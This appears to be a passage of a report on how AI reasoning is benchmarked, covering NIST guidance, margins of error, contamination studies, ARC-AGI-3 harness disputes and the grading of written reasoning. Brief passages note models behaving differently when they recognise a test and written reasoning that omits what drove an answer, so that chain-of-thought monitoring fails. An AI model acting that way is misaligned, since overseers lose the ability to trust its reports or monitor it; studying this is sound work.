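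The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts: whether a model behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it still performs well after small changes such as a rephrased request, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. They measured these with 12 metrics on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

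The study describes its findings as preliminary, and it used only a few benchmarks, which test AI agents rather than reasoning in general. Newer models may be more reliable, but even the best models of November 2026 did noticeably worse on Kelly and colleagues' elementary tasks when they had to succeed every time.

Princeton University asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also found that mistakes in an answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. An agent that is confident and right, but marked wrong, looks overconfident. When they removed faulty tasks from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent's ability to predict its own failures appeared to improve.

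Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), raised a different complaint in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards particular areas by race. The groups conclude that the most important decisions come in the first stage, because a well-run test can still miss the worst harms if nobody chose to measure them. They want explicit tests for discrimination, benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, stricter standards where the stakes are high, and monitoring after a system goes into use.

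The letter is more about fairness than reasoning, but two of its practical findings apply to any automated test. Manual checks of the raw data found invented content and broken prompts that automated scoring had missed. An evaluation that depends on another company's AI model as its judge stops working if the company withdraws that model.

### These questions, or questions of this kind

In February 2026 NIST also published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a statistical report that distinguishes two things a percentage can mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. A claim about reasoning needs at least generalized accuracy, because it is meant to cover more than, say, 198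 particular science questions.

The two have different margins of error. If a model tries each of *n* questions once and gets a share *p* right, the 95% margin for generalized accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 80%, the margin of error is 3.7 points on the 448 questions of the full GPQA and 5.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A score of 80% on Diamond is therefore compatible with a true score from about 74% to 86%. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 6,000 questions.

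Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. Let *B* be the variance that comes from some questions being harder for the model than others, and *W* the variance that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. With *k* attempts at each question, the standard errors are

- √(*W*/(*kn*)) for benchmark accuracy, and
- √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*) for generalized accuracy.

Extra attempts shrink only the part that comes from *W*. Real models fall between two extremes. At one extreme, a model always answers the same 80% of the Diamond questions correctly and always misses the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, but the margin for generalized accuracy stays at 5.6 points however often the tester repeats the test. At the other, a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and 16 attempts cut the margin to 1.4 points.

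Keller and colleagues applied this distinction to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models had significantly different benchmark accuracy but not significantly different generalized accuracy. In these pairs, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the evidence did not show that it would do better on similar questions.

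The study also tried out a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate an ability *a* for each AI model and a difficulty *d* for each question. In its simplest form,

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* − *d*,

where *P* is the chance of a correct answer. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, *P* is about 73%. The method gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than the simple formula, with similar scores. In return, it relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

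Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the estimated difficulties for the models. That may mean that people and models struggle with different things, or that the labels are wrong even for people. In either case, a developer should be wary of treating success on questions that experts consider hard as a sign of expert-like reasoning.

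Splitting the variance can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. In one comparison, models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of penguins and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the penguin task than on the logic task, but their success varied more from question to question. A tester who wanted a more precise score should therefore add questions to the penguin task, and would gain relatively more from extra attempts at each question on the logic task.

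A lead smaller than the margin of error can still reflect a real difference between two models. They usually take the same test, so a tester can compare them question by question. Suppose one gets 160 of the 198 Diamond questions right and the other gets 152, a lead of four points. If there are 30 questions that only one model got right, and the leader got 19 of those, a standard statistical test shows that equally good models would have a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. If there are only 10 such questions and the leader got nine, that would happen about 2% of the time. Readers can't tell which case applies from the overall scores alone, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

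Developers rarely give enough detail for that, and many leads are small. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly or very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were this saturated. On such tests, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model reasons better than another. Error bars don't reveal contamination or a wrong answer key, and adding more contaminated questions makes a misleading score look more precise.

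### International guidance for outside testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In February 2026 it published a list of points its members agreed on, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's fuller guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), is dated July 24.

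*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the American draft but is written for third-party evaluators, who often have little money and rely on other people's benchmarks. Its advice on defining an ability repeats parts of Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. The overlap is unsurprising because someone from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) co-wrote the review, and Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

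The most specific advice concerns *elicitation*, the process of adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs as well as it can. An evaluator who adjusts them on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. The network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five questions to explore by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

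This is sound in principle but makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, it would leave 40 to 59 for the final score, and the margin of error at 80% correct would grow from 5.6 points to between 10 and 12. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator using a benchmark this small might do better to tune on a different one.

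The guidance also recommends how to balance comparability against good performance. Grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, as long as the evaluator records what changed and why. Where an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its marks. The network warns that automating a test can distort it by steering evaluators towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score. This is a particular danger for reasoning, because a final answer is much easier to mark than the argument behind it.

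Evaluators should keep complete logs and read some of them, especially failures, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions, found the answers online, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, which can reveal a badly configured host. This comparison helps find faults, but the document does not discuss how it can make the check less than fully independent if an evaluator looks for bugs only when the scores disagree and stops once they match.

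The document does not cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results, and it mostly leaves agents to other guidance. The network has also not settled which steps matter most when an evaluator can't complete them all. According to UK AISI, another open question is how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them.

### Who has to follow any of this

Almost nobody is required to follow the proposed standards. Bean and colleagues can only ask researchers to use their checklist, although a conference could make it a condition of publication. NIST describes its practices as voluntary, so even a final version of AI 800-2 would not require developers to publish a margin of error or run the discrimination tests that civil rights groups want to make mandatory. The network's document advises evaluators but gives them no right to obtain a model or its settings from the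 developer.

Other arrangements could give some of these ideas more force. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This requirement applies to developers that have signed the code, and to the safety evaluations it covers rather than to reasoning scores in advertisements. In the United States, NIST has announced an agreement between its AI centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. Developers can ignore voluntary guidance, but they may find it harder to ignore a large customer that asks for the same information.

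## What happens when the questions or the test conditions are changed

A checklist can identify weak points in a benchmark, but measuring how much they affect the scores takes an experiment. Researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. Some have changed the questions to see whether a model's success carries over to new ones. Others have changed only the harness, which sometimes affected the score more than replacing the model with its successor.

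### New versions of familiar questions

GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Bean and colleagues examined, has been public since 2021, so a model may simply remember some of the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write roughly 1,200 new problems without help from AI. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of steps per problem, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people get right. A model that has learned school maths should do equally well on both.

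Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 percentage points lower, and some families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, and every model could solve many problems it had never seen. Contamination had raised some scores by a few points but was not the main reason for them.

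In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 questions. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on these than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

The scores also varied widely across the 50 versions of the test, which the Apple team took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Much of this variation could be luck. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or four points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart, even if all the versions are equally hard. A fall in the average over all 5,000 questions is better evidence of fragile reasoning,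 provided the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder.

The most striking result came from adding irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and even OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, lost 17.5. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so the models had probably learned to use every number in a problem. Irrelevant details can mislead people too, and the study did not test any people for comparison.

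### The Tower of Hanoi

Another way to get fresh questions is to use puzzles that can be made in many sizes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used four such puzzles and a simulator that checked every move. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared some of them with versions that answered without thinking first. Thinking gave no advantage on easy puzzles and helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

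The best-known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *T*(1) = 1,

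which gives *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Every extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the method stays the same.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and developers limit how many a model can produce in one answer. Suppose that writing down a move takes ten tokens. Suppose, separately, that a model knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong.

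| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, the list of moves for 12 discs fits within the limit and the list for 13 does not, so every model with this limit would fail at 13, however well it reasoned. A grader who looked only at the final score could not tell this failure from a failure to reason.

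Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this objection within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude. He pointed out that models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short because of its length. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. He also noticed that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of characters have to cross a river under certain rules, had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models got a zero for failing.

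The reply was partly a joke, as Lawsen later explained, and some of its arithmetic was wrong. Its argument about length also doesn't explain all of Apple's results, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was already close to zero at ten discs, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. And many textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model may be able to write one from memory alone.

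*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) tested the competing explanations by repeating two of the puzzles. Asking for the Hanoi moves in small batches made each response much shorter, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. So the output limit explains only part of the Hanoi failures, and the River Crossing failures were mostly due to testing models on puzzles that had no solution.

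Small slips can also explain a sudden collapse. The imaginary model in the table falls from a 77% success rate at eight discs to under 2% at 12 without any change in how it reasons. This is still a weakness for anyone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row, but it is one of execution, and a score for the whole list of moves can't distinguish it from a failure to understand the puzzle. Reporting the position of the first wrong move would help.

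### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, changed the questions more radically to challenge a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, named after a phrase from a well-known 2021 paper. On this view, language models only reproduce shallow patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, and can't form abstractions. Ordinary test questions can't settle this because familiar patterns and the meaning of the question usually lead to the same answer.

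The researchers invented languages to test whether a model can follow rules rather than reproduce familiar patterns. Each prompt describes the rules of a fictional language in plain English, without examples, and the rules call for text that would be very unusual in any real language. If a model produces such text, it can hardly be because it has often seen something similar. Some tasks compare what a model writes after merely seeing a rule with what it writes when told to use it. Others require the model to override the usual relationships between words, or to translate text for which there is an answer key.

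The team collected 50 outputs for each rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, a basic version of Llama, and Qwen, which they tested with thinking on and off. They varied the wording of most prompts in case the results depended on a particular phrase. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, though one of the two translation rules was much harder.

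This study reports a few clear successes, which are enough to refute a claim that models can never do something. It does not measure how often models fail, and Zimmerman and colleagues stress that it does not show that models understand language or reason as people do. These first results also cover only some of the planned rules.

The models in these studies are all far behind the current best. GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model from OpenAI, has beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for the newer GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2, whose official test puzzles are not public. Inconsistency is now a more common problem than outright inability, as Kelly and colleagues found with their elementary tasks.

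### Two settings in ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness can affect scores much more than any of the question changes did for the leading models of their time. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games. A model gets each frame of a simple two-dimensional game as text and chooses an action, without being told the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all the games, but a player who solves them inefficiently loses points. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

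Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. The next generation also scored below 1%, with ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reporting 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had a verified score of 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

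OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 hard to believe because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of past moves as well.

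OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to start from scratch before each move.

The experiment supports OpenAI's diagnosis. Its 13.3% baseline comes from the public games, whereas the verified 7.8% comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Headlines that put GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2% compared scores from different games as well as different harnesses. OpenAI also didn't report a separate score for each setting, so the result doesn't show which setting mattered more.

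François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made specifically for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and their developer did not design them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that this could give some companies an advantage, but thought that was acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

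### GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% and 99.9%

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with both ARC Prize's standard harness and a *provider adapter*. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own memory management features, which for OpenAI were preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does.

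| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The adapter improved the score at every level shown and cut the cost by a third or more. In the games solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. This doesn't quite fit OpenAI's July account, because a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to preserve. Perhaps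 compaction accounts for most of the gain, or the model reasons in the text it writes alongside its moves.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9% and calls the benchmark saturated. Many news reports then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that it did so too, and explains that the comparison is wrong because the 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement for two months.

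GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's summary table dates its score of 100.00% to November 17. The table lists one score per model and does not show the harness. It gives GPT-5.6 a score of 7.78%, so anyone who compares the scores in the table will repeat the mistake. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the annual results that ARC Prize released on December 4, reports the scores by harness.

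| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's summary table, and presumably comes from an adapter because it is so much higher than the standard score.)

All three models score near the top of the scale with adapters, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points and Gemini is far behind. The choice of harness changed the models' scores by 16 to 48 points, even though they are three of the strongest and Epoch AI has found that this choice matters most for weaker models.

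### Which figure measures the model?

The case for the standard harness is that it comes closer to isolating the model. If each company supplies its own memory system, a difference in scores may reflect the companies' software engineering. Outsiders also can't inspect the hidden reasoning that an adapter preserves. A plain interface also exposes weaknesses. A model that can write its own notes but doesn't record what it needs has arguably failed at part of the task, since playing an unfamiliar game requires deciding what to remember.

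But using the same harness for every model does not necessarily put them on equal terms. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it may handicap them more than a competitor's models. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* provides an argument against removing earlier reasoning. It describes an attempt to give people and AI systems exactly the same procedure, and human testers can remember their plans from one move to the next.

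OpenAI's adapter contains no information about the games, so the ability to work out their rules must come from the model. A score of 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra can do this when it can remember its own thinking, and the lower score shows how much it depends on that memory. The score would be weaker evidence if the adapter included hints about the games, which is a good reason for Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom-made software.

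Many harnesses fall in between. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which has a verified score of 30.2%. Its harness records the game's history in log files and retrieves only the relevant parts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model. The entry tests guesses about each game with short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder credits the result to many choices working together, so the score doesn't measure Qwen alone.

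ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published two months before the company's complaint, makes a similar distinction. To find out what a system can do, it recommends the strongest setup a competent user could reasonably build. To compare two systems, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either the same harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance.

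By that standard, both Astra figures are valid. The higher one is more useful to a developer who wants to build on Astra with OpenAI's own tools, and the lower one to a company that plans to switch between suppliers through one simple interface. Neither figure establishes that Astra has the general reasoning ability of a person. ARC Prize itself declined to call the model artificial general intelligence, partly because, as Buntz reports, the games in its test are more limited and predictable than open-ended problems.

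### The price of a score

Like the harness, the amount of computing used in a test can change the score. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC benchmark within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). That increase is between seven and eight doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average. Both scores were correct, but only the lower one used an amount of computing that many customers could afford.

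Spending more per task doesn't always produce a higher score. In ARC Prize's 2025 results for ARC-AGI-2, o3-pro cost $7.55 per task and scored 4.9%, while o3 cost $0.83 and scored 6.5%. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's highest-scoring run was also its cheapest. Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one, and this saved more money than the extra reasoning cost, an effect that can't be seen from the price per token.

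A model's score is sometimes still rising when it reaches the test's token limit. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. That test covered security rather than reasoning in general, but for both, a score at the highest limit tested is a lower bound on what the model can do.

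The company also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $5 per success, which makes it more expensive than a model that costs $2 per attempt but succeeds half the time, at $4 per success. This only works where someone can easily recognise a correct answer. Repeated guesses at a medical diagnosis, for example, are no use if nobody can tell which one is right.

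### What to publish with a score

These experiments suggest several additions to the reporting practices that NIST and others have proposed.

A developer that claims progress in reasoning should publish its model's score on new questions matched to the old ones, alongside the original score. The new set has to be large to reveal a small drop. For a model that gets about 80% right, comparing two sets of 1,200 questions can reliably detect a drop of a little over three points, but comparing two sets of 100 can detect only a drop of about 11 points or more. Someone also needs to check that every new question has a solution and that a complete answer fits within the output limit. Apple's puzzle study included puzzles with no solution, and complete answers to its largest Hanoi puzzles would have exceeded the limit.

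The ARC-AGI-3 dispute was about what the harness kept in memory and what it deleted, and a report that only named the harness would not have revealed this. Readers need to know how the harness treats past reasoning and long histories, which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets, how much effort it applies, and whether the score comes from public or hidden questions. When comparing companies, testers should give the standard and adapter scores side by side, in summary tables as well as in detailed reports. Developers who change a published score should explain why, as Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggests in TNW's article.

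Testers should report the cost per task and, where it makes sense, the cost per success, because a total for the whole test is hard to apply to anything else. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which makes them meaningful to customers. Testers should also say when they make exceptions to their own limits. ARC Prize's policy allows at most $10,000 for one run on its unpublished games, but each Astra run in the table above cost more.

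A model's score at a single budget can't show whether it is near its limit. ARC Prize's leaderboard connects each model's results at different levels of effort, so readers can see where extra thinking stops improving the score. Testers should do the same with at least three budgets, including one that an ordinary customer could afford, and repeat each run. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between Astra's 98.4% and 99.9% with the adapter may be due to chance. The 36-point gap between harnesses at maximum effort is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

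Small evaluators can't afford all of this, especially when one run costs $26,000. They could do the full set of runs on a random sample of the tasks and use a single setup for the rest. Developers have less excuse for skipping runs, since they already test their models at several levels of effort and choose which result to announce.

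## Whether a model's written reasoning can be graded

ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on whether a model could carry its private reasoning from one move to the next, but only the moves counted towards the score. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a test of reasoning should also grade the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, as a maths teacher gives marks for working. Another position paper, *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, also argues that AI reasoning requires a valid process.

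### The case for grading the steps

The argument starts from the definition of reasoning as multi-step search. One example is a search through a row of numbered boxes, where each box contains the number of the next box to open, except for one that contains a prize. Someone looking for the prize has to follow the trail to find out how many boxes they must open.

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes a *forward pass*, a single trip through the layers of the network. The number of layers is fixed, so one pass can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. It can follow a fixed list of steps, such as "apply operation 2, then 1, then 3", but it can't follow a chain of arbitrary length in which each step depends on the one before. Nwadike and colleagues cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal that establishes this kind of limit for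 transformers, the design behind most language models. Later work extends it to some rival designs that carry a memory from one token to the next.

The model can get around the limit by writing down a box number, reading it on the next pass and carrying on. In an idealised version of the theory, a transformer that can write *t* intermediate tokens can reproduce any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A test that allows exactly five steps of working can't measure search, because harder questions need more steps.

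Developers could instead build networks that repeat steps internally, but Nwadike and colleagues argue that developers have to cap the number of these steps because the designs that scale best do most of their work in parallel.

Written steps also have the practical advantage that outsiders can read them. Stephen Hawking could still reason after he lost his speech, but other people needed his speech device to follow his thinking. In principle, researchers could look inside the network instead, but the companies behind many leading models don't share the necessary data. The steps can also take the form of a program the model writes, which a tester can run, or a log of the tools it used, which a tester can replay.

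### Valid steps and faithful steps

A bad method can produce a right answer. A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 crosses out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. On a test with only the first question, a pupil graded only on the answer would get full marks.

The pupil's working is not *valid*. Working is valid if each step follows under the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A grader can recalculate each line of arithmetic, check each move of a puzzle against the rules (as Apple's simulator did for the Tower of Hanoi) or run a proof through a checker such as Lean. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such mechanical checks wherever possible. They accept marking against a rubric as a fallback but consider it weaker evidence.

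*Faithfulness*, a separate property, is whether the model relied on its written steps to reach its answer. To test this, a researcher changes a step and sees whether the answer changes. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The researcher changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it was using that line. If it still answers 408, it may have reached the answer some other way, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. A careful test has to rule out the second possibility.

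The pupil's crossing-out was probably faithful, even though it was invalid. A model can also write a derivation that is valid but unfaithful, by recalling the answer and adding the steps afterward. Nwadike and colleagues say that validity most directly supports a claim about reasoning ability. Which property matters more depends on what the reader needs. Someone who needs a proof can rely on a valid one however the model found it, but someone who wants to predict how the model will handle the next problem also needs to know whether it used the steps it wrote.

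Researchers disagree about how unfaithful written reasoning is. In experiments that Nwadike and colleagues cite, models often gave the same answer after someone paraphrased their reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors. Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2025 that many tests of faithfulness are too strict, because a model passes only if it mentions everything that influenced its answer. A hint can affect the answer through the written steps even if those steps never mention it.

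That reply may be fair to the models, but it won't reassure anyone who has to rely on their written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports an example from difficult medical diagnosis, a task on which models need written reasoning to reach the answer. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Sex is sometimes a good reason to prefer one diagnosis to another, but a doctor who read the reasoning could not tell that it had played a part, let alone judge whether it was a good reason in that case.

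### How CoT-Pass@k counts sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a way to put validity into a score. The usual metric, Pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question gives the right answer. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them are right, then

Pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

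where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. CoT-Pass@*k* uses the same formula but replaces *c* with *d*, the number of attempts in which both the answer and the steps are right.

Suppose a model tries the fraction question ten times. It answers 1/4 six times, but in four of those attempts it only crossed out the sixes. So *c* is 6 and *d* is 2.

| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Pass@*k* | CoT-Pass@*k* |
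|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 97% | 53% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The bad method scores lower on the metric when *k*, the number of attempts, is small. By ten attempts the difference is gone, because one sound solution is enough for full credit.

CoT-Pass@*k* relies on another AI model to decide which reasoning steps are right. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges notice mistakes. They took 720 correct solutions to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four damaged copies of each. In one, they changed a number in the middle of the working but kept the right answer. In another, they changed only the final answer. In a third, they replaced the right answer with the same wrong one wherever it appeared, so that the working seemed to support it. Three AI judges, including R1-distill, which the metric's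 creators had used, then marked every version.

| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the working, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Undamaged working, wrong answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

(In the fourth copy, the researchers deleted the last quarter of the working. This lowered acceptance by only three to eight points.)

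The second row matters most, because CoT-Pass@*k* only considers solutions with right answers. On these, the judges accepted the damaged working about as often as the original. This may be because V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were mainly checking whether the working matched the answer. In the last two rows, both were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the working agreed with it, although that version contained more errors.

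Taşaltı and colleagues did not check each changed number by hand, so some may have been in side calculations that didn't affect the argument. They also used open models as judges rather than the strongest models available. But they cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which frontier models accepted as flawless up to half of a set of solutions that had right answers but invalid reasoning.

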